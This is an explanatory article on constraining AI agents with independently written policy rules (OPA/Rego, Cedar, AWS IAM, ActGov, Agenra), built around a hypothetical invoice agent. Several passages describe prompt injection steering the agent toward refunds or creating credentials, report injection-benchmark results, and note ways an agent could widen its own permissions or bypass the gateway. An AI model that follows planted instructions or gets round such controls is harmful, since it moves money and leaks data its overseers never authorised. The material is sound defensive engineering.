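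Frequency is a much weaker guide to authorisation. The invoice agent might read the wrong customers' records every day, and a miner would permit it to continue. The miner could also leave out a particular kind of refund that the company might need only once a year.

Even in ordinary software, the method works poorly when faults are common. Ammons and colleagues tested whether it could find a rule about copying and pasting in programs for X11, a windowing system. Under the rule, a program that takes control of the selected text must supply the timestamp of the event that prompted it. The miner could not find the rule when trained on all the programs, because several of them violated it. The researchers first had to remove the recordings that contained violations.

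To do this, they generated a specification from one program's recording and checked 15 others against it as it grew. An expert examined each failure, then either rejected the recording or added it to the training data and generated a broader specification. Four recordings passed and 11 failed. Six failures came from acceptable behaviour that the specification was still too narrow to cover, two from bugs, and three from harmless violations by programs that used the mechanism for something else.

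The expert could sort these cases because an X11 manual already stated the rule in English. The harmless violations, in turn, showed that the manual should have specified when the rule applies.

Programmers do something similar by hand when they inherit code without tests. In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers describes writing a test with a placeholder for the expected result, running it to see what the code returns, and pasting that result into the test. The test then fails if a later edit changes the behaviour. The ploeh blog's *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) warns that the recorded behaviour may not be correct or desirable. The test detects changes because it is a frozen baseline, and a programmer who pasted in the new result after every edit would never see it fail.

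Feathers describes a function that strips tags from text and also removes an empty pair of angle brackets. Whether this is a bug depends on the context. He suggests investigating further or talking to users, and often keeping the test unless the programmer has established that the behaviour is wrong. He once fixed a bug and got complaints from users who had come to depend on it.

That default makes sense for formatting text, but it is riskier for permissions. If an unexplained refund permission stays in place until someone proves it wrong, the agent can issue refunds in the meantime. A reviewer has good reason to reverse the default and remove the permission until someone explains why the agent needs it.

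### Turning denials into permissions

SELinux, a security system for Linux, labels processes and files, blocks any access that its policy does not allow, and logs the denial. Its *audit2allow* tool scans the log and writes rules that might have allowed the refused operations, according to the tool's manual page. Red Hat's *Allowing Access* gives the example of a program called certwatch, which tried to write to a directory with the general label "var_t". The tool turned that one refused write into a standing rule that lets certwatch write to any directory with that label.

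Used carelessly, audit2allow cancels the main benefit of frozen rules. A denial shows that a program has attempted something new, and audit2allow generates a rule to permit it. If a team accepted every suggestion, P would expand to include whatever its programs had attempted, and the denials would stop. Claude Code's "don't ask again" option can expand a rule file in the same way, although a user approves each addition.

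Android's *Validate SELinux* shows how dangerous a suggested rule can be. A background service on a phone tried to read and write a device file that gives access to the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and SELinux logged a denial. From that entry, audit2allow suggests a rule that would let the service write to kernel memory, which the document calls "a glaring security hole".

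The manual page tells reviewers to make sure that the newly permitted operations pose no security threat, and says that narrower labels are often better than the tool's sometimes broad changes. Red Hat recommends posting generated rules to a public mailing list for review. Android's *Validation & Debugging* tells developers never to copy the output blindly, because the suggested rules remove the denial but don't necessarily make the system secure. If a program requests permission to override ordinary file permissions, it tells developers to refuse the request and correct the file permissions. In some cases, it advises changing the program instead of the policy.

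Following this advice requires knowledge that isn't in the log. Android's *Write SELinux policy* describes a media service that could not reach the graphics chip because the chip's device file still had the default label for its directory. Accepting the tool's suggestion would have given the service access to everything else with that label. The correct fix was to give the file its own label. The service then needed no new permission, because Android's core policy already let it use the graphics chip.

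Android also has "neverallow" rules, which prohibit certain permissions, including many that involve default labels. Android's developers write these rules separately from the denial log, so a neverallow rule can prohibit a permission that audit2allow suggests.

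## How is an independent specification written as code and checked?

Like Android's neverallow rules, an independent specification for an agent starts from what must not happen. Its author lists the harmful outcomes and the ones the job requires, then works out which of the agent's tools can cause each one. The author then writes the rules in a language that software can evaluate, tests them and installs them at the enforcement point. This practice, called policy-as-code, is older than AI agents, so much of what engineers know about its failures comes from using it on ordinary servers.

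### From harms to effects

An effect is a change or disclosure that an action causes, such as money moving or a message leaving the company. The owner of the invoice agent might start from four harms and turn each into a rule about effects:

| Harm | Rule | Tools it concerns in release 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The company loses money by mistake | No action may move money | None |
| A customer's details reach someone else | Messages may go only to the customer who asked | Email tool |
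| The agent reads records it has no reason to read | It may read only the records of the customer who asked | Both lookup tools |
| A customer gets no answer | It must be able to read that customer's records and send a reply | All three |

The last row is needed because blocking everything would satisfy a specification with only prohibitions. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents with an analyser that checks for this problem. The analyser searches a limited model of the calls an agent could make. If it finds no forbidden action, it looks for at least one useful run and labels the policy "vacuous" if there is none.

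A rule about an effect covers more than a rule about a tool. If the owner writes "block the refund tool" and a later release adds a tool that settles disputes by paying the customer, the rule doesn't cover the new tool. "No action may move money" covers both, and its author doesn't have to anticipate either one. The difference matters less when the enforcement point blocks every tool that nobody has approved. But a developer will eventually approve a whole group of billing tools at once, and the effect rule will still block the ones that move money.

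The enforcement point can apply such a rule only if someone has recorded which tools move money, and this is the weak step in the method. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' tests, the policy was correct, but a tool that processed deletions in batches was registered with fewer effects than it had, so the monitor let through a deletion that nobody had declared.

Labelling a tool correctly requires knowing what its code does, so the generators that read source code can help here too by drafting the list of effects for a person to correct. A tool that runs shell commands is the hardest to label because it can cause almost any effect. If it were labelled accurately, most effect rules would block it, so its owner has to confine it with a sandbox or leave it out.

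### The invoice agent's rules in Rego

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source policy engine that makes decisions but doesn't enforce them. The enforcement point sends OPA a structured description of each proposed call, then runs or blocks the call according to OPA's decision. This lets a security team change the rules without changing the agent, but OPA can't stop a program that doesn't follow its decisions.

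OPA works from two kinds of information. The *input* describes the current request, and the *data* is background information that OPA has already loaded. For the invoice agent, the data could hold the tool labels and the customers' addresses:

```json
{
  "tool_effects": {
    "get_invoice":  ["read_record"],
    "get_customer": ["read_record"],
    "send_email":   ["send_message"],
    "issue_refund": ["move_money"]
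  },
  "customers": { "c17": { "email": "ana@example.com" } }
}
```

The rules are in Rego, OPA's policy language:

```rego
package invoice_agent

default allow := false

effects := data.tool_effects[input.tool]

permitted contains "read_record" if {
    input.args.customer == input.customer
}

permitted contains "send_message" if {
    input.args.to == data.customers[input.customer].email
}

allow if {
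    count(effects) > 0
    every effect in effects { effect in permitted }
    not "move_money" in effects
}
```

All the conditions inside one pair of braces must hold. The two "permitted" rules build a set of effects acceptable for this call, and "allow" is true only if every effect of the tool is in that set.

Suppose customer c17 asks about a bill, and the agent proposes an email to ana@example.com. The enforcement point sends OPA this input:

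```json
{ "customer": "c17", "tool": "send_email",
  "args": { "to": "ana@example.com" } }
```

OPA looks up the tool and finds one effect, "send_message". The address matches the one on file for c17, so "send_message" joins the permitted set. All three conditions of "allow" hold, so OPA returns true and the enforcement point sends the email. If the agent had chosen any other address, the permitted set would have been empty and OPA would have returned false. So these rules still limit recipients after release 3, when the email tool can send to any address.

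Now suppose release 2 is running, and text planted in a customer's message persuades the agent to propose a $40 refund:

```json
{ "customer": "c17", "tool": "issue_refund",
  "args": { "customer": "c17", "amount": 40 } }
```

The tool's only effect is "move_money". The permitted set contains "read_record", because the customer number matches, but it doesn't contain "move_money". The "allow" rule therefore fails, so OPA returns the default value, false, and the enforcement point blocks the refund.

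The "customer" field has to come from the surrounding program, which can read it from the support ticket. If the model filled it in, the same planted text could change it.

The last condition in the "allow" rule changes no decision today, because nothing in the file permits moving money. If a colleague later adds a rule permitting small refunds, the condition will keep refunds blocked until someone deliberately removes the prohibition as well. The first condition, a count, is needed because an "every" test over an empty list is true, according to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*. Without the count, a tool that a developer had registered with an empty list of effects would pass every check.

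Rego also distinguishes false from undefined. A rule is undefined if it refers to a field that doesn't exist or if its conditions don't hold. Even a comparison such as "not equal to true" is undefined when the value it tests is undefined. The line "default allow := false" makes "allow" false when it would otherwise be undefined, and Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends it for access control. If the invoice agent called a tool missing from the table, "effects" would be undefined, the conditions for "allow" would fail, and the default would block the call.

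In a demonstration built by Red Hat, OPA lets an agent working for a user access only what both the user's permissions and the agent's own configuration allow. One user, Bob, can read three of five documents himself, but only two through an agent configured for finance and engineering. OPA rejects any request from an agent that isn't acting for a user. The agents contain no permission logic, so developers can deploy the same agent twice with different limits.

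### Testing the rules

Rego's "with" keyword lets a test replace the input or the data. A test for the invoice agent could submit the refund above and require that "allow" not be true. Tests like this are easy to write, but a test for a refusal can pass for the wrong reason. If its author misspells the tool's name, OPA can't find the tool and refuses the call anyway, so the test passes without reaching the rule about money. It is safer to write tests in pairs that differ in one detail, such as an email to the customer's own address, which should be allowed, and the same email to another address, which should be refused.

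Replacing the data in a test has a similar drawback. A test with its own table of tool effects will pass even if the table in use has no entry for refunds or mislabels them.

Some mistakes come from translating English into logic. *Policy Language* gives the example of a rule that no application may be named "bitcoin-miner". A common first attempt checks for an application with some other name, so a single harmless application satisfies it even if a miner is also running. If the invoice agent's email tool accepted a list of recipients, the same mistake would allow a message to both the right customer and a stranger. The rule has to require that every recipient be the customer.

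Shivakumar and colleagues measured how much such slips matter by making 67 systematic changes to a policy and analysing each result. Five changes made the policy too permissive, 22 made it block legitimate work, and two did both. Seven produced files that the system refused to load. The other 31 did not change the analyser's verdicts. Each of those 31 edits may have been harmless, or the modelled runs may never have depended on the part it changed.

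### Cedar

Cedar is a newer policy language that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, created and then donated to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts OPA. Branscombe (2026), in *Cedar*, describes it as both a language and a formally verified engine, which means that its developers have proved properties of the engine mathematically. Cedar has two kinds of rules, permit and forbid. If a company wanted its agent to pay small refunds, it could write:

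```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.account_frozen };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is what the request acts on, and the context holds details such as the tool's arguments. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. It allows a $200 refund on an ordinary account. A $600 refund matches no permit rule, so Cedar refuses it by default. A $200 refund on a frozen account matches both rules, and Cedar refuses it because the forbid rule overrides the permit rule. The forbid rule isn't limited to specific tools, so it also covers tools that developers add later.

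A Cedar schema lists the actions that exist and the type of each argument. A validator checks the rules against the schema before anyone installs them and rejects a rule that names a nonexistent tool or compares an amount with a piece of text. It can't determine whether a limit, such as $500, is the right one.

Cedar is also simple enough for a program to translate rules into logical formulas and compare them. To run a containment check on an edited policy, a solver looks for a request *q* that the new rules allow and the old ones refuse:

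∃*q*: allow_new(*q*) ∧ ¬allow_old(*q*)

If no such request exists, the edit has added no permissions. If one exists, the solver returns it as an example. Unlike a test suite, the check covers every request the formulas can describe. (AWS also runs solver checks on its cloud access policies.)

AWS's documentation contains a small error that an independent specification could catch. *Understanding Cedar policies* sets two requirements for a refund tool: only the user John may process refunds, and refunds must be "$500 or less". The accompanying rule tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500. The rule is valid Cedar and fits the schema. A solver could find the mismatch only if someone had written the requirement as a second formula. Checking that the rule allows nothing beyond the requirement would still miss the error. Checking for requests that the requirement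 allows but the rule blocks would return the $500 refund.

### How AgentCore Policy divides the work

On March 3, 2026, AWS made the Policy feature generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for building and running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the rules sit outside the agent's code, in a policy engine attached to the gateway that enforces them.

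A developer registers a tool with the gateway by supplying a file that describes its arguments. The service then automatically generates the Cedar schema from the gateway's list of tools, as AWS's *Schema constraints* explains, and every rule has to fit that schema. So, in the terms used earlier, R supplies the vocabulary from the system, while A supplies the rules from people who decide what the agent should do.

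This division avoids the errors that come from copying tool names by hand. A rule that refers to a tool or argument missing from the schema fails validation. When release 2 adds the refund tool, the schema gains a new action but no new permission. Unless an existing rule already permits every tool, the gateway refuses refunds until someone writes a rule that permits them.

However, the vocabulary contains only what the tool definitions declare. If the email tool secretly copied each message to another server, the schema would have no term for the copy, and no rule about the tool's arguments could forbid it. Validation also gives no warning about release 3. The email tool's recipient is text both before and after the change, so the schema stays the same.

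People can also describe a rule in plain English. AWS says the service turns the description into candidate Cedar rules, validates them against the tool schema and uses automated reasoning to check safety conditions. It also identifies rules that are too permissive or too restrictive. A rule that permits everything is easy to recognise from its logic alone. But if the author meant $50 and the generated rule allows $500, the logic is sound, so the author has to notice the wrong number.

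AWS has extended the feature since March. Its documentation now tells users to write rules in Dogwood, which AWS describes as an open-source language that accepts every valid Cedar rule and adds temporal conditions and guardrail conditions. Guardrail conditions let a rule depend on a separate safety check. A solver can reason about an amount or a user's name, but it is much harder to prove anything about what an outside filter will flag. *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (Gibson, 2026) reported on December 4 that guardrails from other companies had become generally available in AgentCore Policy. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported on December 2 that AWS had also previewed separate identities for individual agents and further rule checks.

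### Letting a model propose the rules

Writing rules for hundreds of tools takes time, and a language model could draft them. But rules that a model drafts by reading the tools and past runs are derived rules, with the weaknesses already described. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by not letting the model install its own drafts.

ActGov first reduces every tool call to a record with a fixed set of fields. The system supplies some fields directly, such as whether the tool sends data outwards, whether it deletes something, and whether the user's task called for either. A language model fills in others by choosing from a short list of values, such as whether an email address came from the user or from untrusted text. Because each field has a limited number of values, a solver can examine every possible record.

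The model receives the tool descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks and records of attacks, and proposes rules. Attack records may only restrict permissions, never add them. A solver called Z3 then tests the proposed rules against fixed security assertions. For each assertion, it looks for a record *r* and a verdict *v* that satisfy

∃*r*, *v*: Domain(*r*) ∧ Policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬Assertion(*r*, *v*)

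Z3 looks for a possible record for which the rules give a verdict that the assertion forbids. For example, if the assertion is "block any action that sends data outwards unless the task calls for sending" and the draft rules allow an outgoing message during a read-only task, Z3 returns that record as a counterexample, and the model has to revise the rules. Once Z3 finds no counterexample to any assertion, an administrator reviews and confirms the rules. ActGov then freezes them, and no solver runs while the agent works.

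Only the assertions and the administrator's review are independent here. The model derives everything else from the tools and their recorded use. The solver, Z3, can only find violations of the assertions it is given, so if none of them covers refunds, it can't detect an improper refund.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rules on two benchmarks, AgentDyn and AgentDojo, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model:

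| Benchmark and rules | Attacks that succeeded | Unattacked tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, no defence | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| AgentDyn, rules developed on AgentDyn | 0.7% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn, rules developed on AgentDojo | 0% | 10.0% |
| AgentDojo, no defence | 6.1% | 87.8% |
| AgentDojo, rules developed on AgentDojo | 0% | 75.5% |
| AgentDojo, rules developed on AgentDyn | 0% | 22.4% |

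The rules stopped nearly all the attacks but also some legitimate work. Across the four models tested, completion of unattacked tasks fell by 0 to 17 percentage points on AgentDyn and by 4 to 14 points on AgentDojo. Moving the rules to the other benchmark blocked most of the work. Of the 19 published rules, eight apply to both benchmarks, including those on sending data outwards and deleting things. The other 11, such as a rule on reading a bank balance after a payment, apply to only one.

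In these tests, a strong model, GPT-5.5, drafted the rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. In a separate AgentDyn experiment without human review, three weaker models each drafted rules over five rounds from half the development data. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 53% of unattacked tasks under the best set of rules and 28% under the worst. The solver checked for security violations, so it didn't flag rules that blocked too much. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human review, because the drafting model, the number of rounds and the amount of data also changed.

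Z3's guarantee also applies only to the records, not to the real calls they describe. If the model that fills in a record marks an attacker's address as supplied by the user, the rules will correctly process a false record. The design assumes that the user's original request is trustworthy and that no action can bypass the check.

### A monitor with proofs

Agenra addresses a different risk, that the software applying the rules may contain mistakes. Its central component is written in Lean, a programming language that supports computer-checked mathematical proofs. The proofs cover the functions that match a call to a permission, count how often the agent has used that permission, and track where a value came from.

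The main example is an agent that must send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. The policy defines the email tool's effect as "send a message to this recipient". It also requires the recipient's address to come from a designated directory lookup and the body to come from a tool that removes the private fields. Every effect needs a matching permission on two lists, one for the user and one for the application. Agenra uses up the permission before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, so an agent can't keep retrying a send that may have worked.

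An early version of the policy lacked the requirement about the body, so it let the agent send Alice any text classed as public, even text from an unrelated source. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls captured from live agents, the monitor allowed five that a handwritten guard for the same task had refused. With the missing rule in place, it rejected all five and still allowed all six legitimate ways of delivering the report. The proofs held throughout because they concern how the monitor applies a policy, not whether the policy is complete. Even the improved version lets the agent run attacker-written text through the cleaning tool and then send the result, and preventing this requires another rule.

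Agenra also shows how a simple containment check can fail. Suppose a task may delete file A once and file B once. The policy has two permissions, which the monitor tries in order: one deletion of B, then one deletion of A. Someone widens the first permission to cover either file. Each individual action the old policy allowed is still allowed, so a check on individual actions detects no problem. But if the agent deletes A first, it uses up the first permission, and the second doesn't cover B, so the legitimate job fails halfway. The agent can now also delete A twice, which nobody intended.

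To catch this, Agenra compares whole sequences of calls under the old and new policies. On 51 policy changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, it certified all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence working and none of the 30 that broke one. The certificate shows only that old sequences still work. For example, Agenra certifies a change that raises the limit on emails to Alice from one to two, because every old sequence still works, even though the change also permits a second email. The owner has to check separately that a change adds nothing harmful.

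In tests with live agents, fixed attacks made one unguarded model send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and another in 1 of 20. Agenra and the hand-written guard each reduced both counts to zero. The case for Agenra therefore depends more on making later policy changes checkable than on blocking these particular attacks.

The proofs don't cover the layer of ordinary Python that translates the policy, passes calls to the verified core and runs the tools. They also assume the tool labels are correct, which is how the mislabelled batch deletion got through.

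### When the check fails or never runs

Even a correct policy can fail to protect anything if the enforcement point doesn't reach the policy engine, supplies the wrong facts or doesn't act on the answer. The best-documented examples of these failures come from Gatekeeper, which applies OPA rules to Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster of machines. Before Kubernetes changes the cluster, it sends the request to Gatekeeper and waits for a decision.

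Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* states that the default setting for these checks is "Ignore". If Gatekeeper is down or doesn't answer in time, Kubernetes makes the change without checking it, which engineers call failing open. A second check applies to changes to the labels that can exempt a namespace (part of a cluster) from all the rules. It fails closed, so Kubernetes refuses the change when Gatekeeper is unreachable.

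lir1ka (2024) reported that when Gatekeeper was unreachable, Kubernetes refused to create a namespace but still created a pod, the basic unit of running software. A contributor to the project replied that the general check was set to "Ignore" by default and that the user had to change the setting.

Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains a risk of changing the fail-open default. If an administrator made Gatekeeper fail closed and every machine in the cluster then disappeared, Gatekeeper would be down too, because it runs on those machines. Kubernetes couldn't add a new machine without Gatekeeper's approval, and Gatekeeper couldn't restart without a new machine, so someone would have to remove the check by hand. *Fail Open Mitigation*, from Styra, the company that created OPA, also recommends failing open for checks that apply to everything in a cluster, with monitoring to find violations that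 were let through.

That recommendation doesn't transfer well to agents. Monitoring works for a forbidden pod because the pod is still there to find and remove. According to Gatekeeper's documentation, deletions leave nothing to audit. Finding a sent email or a paid refund in a log doesn't undo it. The deadlock is also less likely, since an agent's policy engine seldom needs the agent in order to start. If the invoice agent's check failed closed, customers would wait longer for replies until someone fixed the check.

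Missing data causes subtler failures, especially in rules that list reasons to refuse. *Policy Language* describes a rule that should report any user whose location isn't on an approved list. Its error message includes the user's name. If the input has no name, one common way of building the message makes the whole rule undefined, so it reports nothing, even though the name doesn't affect the decision. A program that allows any request without reported violations would let this one through. Open Policy Agent recommends a newer way of building messages that tolerates missing values. Requiring a positive reason to allow each call, as the invoice agent's rules do, is safer because missing information then usually leads to a refusal.

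Stale data can be worse, because nothing is undefined and the rules appear to work normally. OPA usually receives its rules and data in packages called bundles. Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference* describes bundle updates as eventually consistent, so some copies of OPA may still use the old version for a time after a change. If a thief takes over a customer's email account and the company changes her address, the invoice agent could still send her bill to the thief until the new data arrives.

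The enforcement point can also misread an undefined result. When a program asks OPA for a decision that is undefined, OPA replies with the web status code 200, which normally means success, and leaves out the "result" field. A program that checked only the status code would treat the reply as permission. In 2025, Robinyo, a user of the APISIX web gateway, ran into a reply that contained an identifier for the decision but no result, which the gateway logged as an invalid decision. A misspelled rule name in the enforcement point's request is enough to cause such a reply. The line "default allow := false" doesn't prevent this, because it sets a default only for the rule with the correct name. In Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy language, by contrast, a policy whose main rule is undefined counts as false, according to HashiCorp's *Language*.

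Finally, a correct rule may not be enforced. Gatekeeper doesn't check deletions until an administrator adds "DELETE" to the list of operations that Kubernetes sends it, so a rule against deleting a database has no effect on a default installation. AgentCore Policy checks only calls that pass through its gateways. If the invoice agent also had a password for the payment service and could run shell commands, it could pay a refund without going through the gateway. AWS also provides a "LOG_ONLY" mode for testing, in which the policy engine evaluates every rule and records its decisions but blocks nothing. If a team forgot to switch to "ENFORCE", the agent would still carry out the calls that the log recorded as refused.

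Tests of the rules can't reveal any of this, because they call the policy engine directly. A team can find out by having the deployed agent attempt a forbidden but harmless action, such as emailing an outside address the team controls, and checking that the email never arrives. Repeating the attempt with the policy engine switched off shows whether the agent's enforcement point fails open.

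## What has cloud access management learned from using both approaches?

AWS gives its customers tools for both approaches. A developer can generate a program's permissions from its activity logs, and a security team can write a separate limit that those permissions can't exceed. AWS also runs a solver that tests whether one policy allows only what another policy allows.

### Grants and ceilings

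AWS manages permissions through a service called Identity and Access Management (IAM). A program such as the invoice agent runs under a role, an identity that supplies it with temporary credentials. When the program asks to do something, AWS refuses unless a policy allows it. AWS (2025) describes the order of the decision. The software first searches every applicable policy for a rule that explicitly denies the request, and a single match is enough to refuse it. Otherwise, the request normally needs an allow rule from each kind of policy that applies:

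- An identity policy grants permissions to a user or role.
- A permissions boundary sets the maximum for one user or role, and grants nothing.
- A service control policy (SCP) sets the maximum for whole accounts in a company's AWS organisation, and grants nothing either.

If these policies allow the sets of actions I, B and S, the permission envelope is P = I ∩ B ∩ S.

Suppose the invoice agent's developers write its identity policy, the security team wrote its boundary at release 1, and head office writes the SCP. In release 2, the developers add a refund function and permission to call it. They also copy in a rule that allows every database action.

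| Request | Identity policy | Boundary | SCP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice file | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Delete an invoice file | Silent | Allows | Allows | Refused |
| Call the refund function | Allows | Silent | Allows | Refused |
| Delete a database backup | Allows | Allows | Denies | Refused |

The security team did not have to foresee refunds, because its boundary covers only storage, the customer database and email. A new kind of action stays outside the boundary until the team adds it. The boundary is broader than the job requires, since it would allow the agent to delete invoices, but the identity policy does not grant that permission. This arrangement suits the condition N ⊆ P ⊆ A. The identity policy can follow N, the needed actions, and change with every release, while the boundary stays close to A, the authorised actions, and rarely changes.

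A developer who wrote both policies would probably put the refund function in both. In an arrangement AWS describes, a central team therefore writes the boundary, and developers can create a role only if they attach it. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives a similar example, in which an administrator, María, lets her colleague Zhang create users only if each one has the company's boundary. When Zhang forgets to attach it, AWS refuses to create the user. María has also explicitly denied him permission to edit the boundary or remove it from any user.

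A permissions boundary doesn't limit every grant, though. A resource, such as a file store or a stored password, can have its own policy, and within one account AWS usually allows a request if either the identity policy or the resource's policy grants it. If the resource's policy names a user or a specific session of a role, the grant works even when the boundary doesn't mention the action. In AWS's example, a user called Nikhil can read a stored secret this way, although his boundary doesn't mention the service that holds it. He still can't access the company's log files, because his boundary explicitly denies it.

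So a boundary that leaves out an action is weaker than one that forbids it. In the table, the refund is blocked only because the boundary doesn't list it. If refunds must never happen, the security team should add an explicit denial.

SCPs don't have this gap, but they have other exceptions. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, they limit even an account administrator with full permissions, but they don't apply to the organisation's management account. SCPs therefore wouldn't limit an agent running there. They also don't apply to service-linked roles, which AWS's own services use to act in a customer's account.

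### Ninety days of logs

IAM Access Analyzer, AWS's toolset for examining permissions, can generate an identity policy from a role's past activity. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, a developer chooses the role and a period of up to 90 days. The tool then reads the account's activity log, CloudTrail, for that period and produces a policy template. The template lists the individual actions the role used in some services. For other services, the tool can identify only the service used, and the developer picks the actions from a menu. The template also has placeholders where the developer can enter the specific files or servers the role may reach.

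AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer makes it easier to implement least privilege permissions* follows a fictional developer who is about to launch a shopping application. She tested it over the last 15 days, so she has the tool analyze activity from that period. The tool finds that the application used a message queue but doesn't list the queue actions. She knows that the application sends and receives messages, so she adds both actions.

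The generated policy grants the permissions the application used during 15 days of testing, before any holiday customers arrived, plus the ones Sofía remembered to add. AWS describes these as only the required permissions, which isn't strictly accurate. Its documentation also recommends analyzing the shortest possible period so that the tool finishes sooner, which is poor advice for a role with occasional duties. Customers can't analyze more than 90 days, which AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* gives as both the default and the maximum.

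Three documented limits affect what the template contains:

- The tool doesn't identify individual data events, such as reading a file from Amazon S3, AWS's storage service. The invoice agent could read thousands of invoices during the period without the template listing permission to read one.
- The template never includes "iam:PassRole", because CloudTrail doesn't track it. This permission lets someone hand a role to an AWS service, for example to a new server that will then act with that role's permissions.
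- The tool reviews every event in the log, including requests that AWS refused.

The gap around "iam:PassRole" is a problem because the permission is sensitive. A person who can pass a powerful role to a server they control can use that role's permissions themselves. The developer has to write this rule without log data.

AWS's documentation confirms that the tool reviews refused requests but doesn't specify whether the template includes them, so a reviewer should check. Suppose the invoice agent's role starts a temporary server each January 5 to produce annual tax statements. On September 12, text planted in a customer's email leads the agent to try to create an access key, a long-lasting credential that would work outside the agent. AWS refuses the request. On September 30, the team generates a policy from the previous 90 days, which began on July 3.

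| Action | Last attempt | Authorised? | In the template? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the tax-statement server | January 5, succeeded | Yes | No, it is outside the period |
| Read an invoice file | September 30, succeeded | Yes | No, someone must add it |
| Create an access key | September 12, refused | No | Possibly, because the tool reviews refusals |

If the team accepts the template and adds only the permission to read files, the tax statements fail in January and someone will notice. A permission to create access keys would cause no error, so it could remain until an attacker used it through another planted email. If the tax server needs a role of its own, the job also needs "iam:PassRole", which the template would have omitted even if the period had included January.

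IAM Policy Autopilot, a newer tool released at AWS's conference in late 2025, is designed to turn refusals into permissions. The user pastes in the error message, and the tool repairs the policy. 臼田 (2026), in *検証中にAccessDenied?*, recommends it for fixing permission errors during testing. It is the cloud version of audit2allow, and someone still needs to ask whether the refusal was right. The tool can also run through MCP, so an agent could call it after a refusal. The agent could then widen its own permissions if the tool's credentials allowed it, which is a good reason to put a boundary on those credentials.

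### Turning policies into logic

In 2018 Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova, the engine behind AWS's containment checks. Zelkova turns a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. If the policy has allow rules A₁, A₂ and so on, and deny rules D₁, D₂ and so on, the formula is

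(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

Allow and deny rules thus combine in the same way as Cedar's permit and forbid rules.

The paper's example is a university course folder containing an exam and its answers. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both files. Policy Y lets everyone read anything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. Leaving out the action, which is always "read", the formulas are:

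X = (student ∧ exam) ∨ (assistant ∧ (exam ∨ answers))

Y = (any file in the folder) ∧ ¬(student ∧ answers)

As in Cedar, the containment check looks for a counterexample, here a request that satisfies X ∧ ¬Y. Such a request would have to be for a file outside the folder or come from a student requesting the answers. X allows neither, so no such request exists and X ⊆ Y. In the other direction, the solver finds many requests that satisfy Y ∧ ¬X. For example, someone with no connection to the university can read the answers under Y, because its author thought only about hiding them from students.

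Searching a policy's text for suspicious patterns would miss some mistakes of this kind. Backes and colleagues give two nearly identical policies for a message queue, each meant to accept messages from a single source. One requires every source named in the request to be the approved one. If a request names no source, the condition is true, so anyone can send a message. (Rego's "every" is also true for an empty list.) Zelkova correctly identifies the flawed policy as open to the world and the other as closed.

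A security team can start with a reference policy that expresses a single prohibition and add others later, without describing everything a system may do. Suppose the university wants people to read course files only from its own network. An administrator writes one rule allowing reads from that network and another allowing every action other than reading. The reference blocks only reads from elsewhere, so any policy that allows nothing beyond this reference meets the requirement.

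The checks are fast enough to run whenever someone edits a policy. In a random sample of one million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. In 2018, AWS services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. Comparing two policies can also show that neither contains the other, as *Incomparable Minima* found among Google's and Microsoft's permissions. If the solver runs out of time or encounters something it can't handle, Zelkova returns "unknown".

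### Why one policy at a time is not enough

Each of Zelkova's formulas describes a single policy, but AWS combines several policies to decide a request. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show why checking each policy separately can give the wrong answer. In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read a file in a bucket (a storage container) that belongs to account 222. The bucket's policy grants access to account 111 without naming Ace, so that policy alone doesn't allow the request. But if Ace's identity policy permits the read, AWS allows it, because account 111 can pass its access on to its own roles. A tool that required both policies to allow the request separately would wrongly report that Ace couldn't read the file.

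Barnett and colleagues built a model that represents this delegation explicitly. They then generated about 1,500 test cases covering the combinations of policy types and outcomes, and ran each through the model, the real authorisation software and a program they had written from AWS's public documentation. The model and the software agreed in every case. The program based on the documentation missed two edge cases, one of which concerned the interaction between permissions boundaries and an unusual kind of deny rule.

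The researchers had designed the model to match the software line by line, so the perfect agreement shows that they translated it accurately. The comparison found discrepancies only with the documentation, which was a more independent account of how AWS should behave. A mismatch between a description and a system doesn't show which of them is wrong. In this case, AWS changed the documentation rather than the system, and it now warns customers to avoid that combination.

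Amazon also uses the model to check its own permission ceilings. Before Amazon changes an SCP, a tool tests whether the change would permit any access that should never be allowed (P ⊆ A) and whether it would block permissions that applications need (N ⊆ P). Someone has to supply both the list of forbidden access and the list of needed permissions.

### What a passed check leaves open

AWS opened containment checks to customers in November 2023, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023). One check compares an edited policy with a reference, which may be its previous version. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, PASS means the edited policy allows nothing new, and FAIL means it might. When the solver can't decide, the check fails, so an uncertain case goes to a person.

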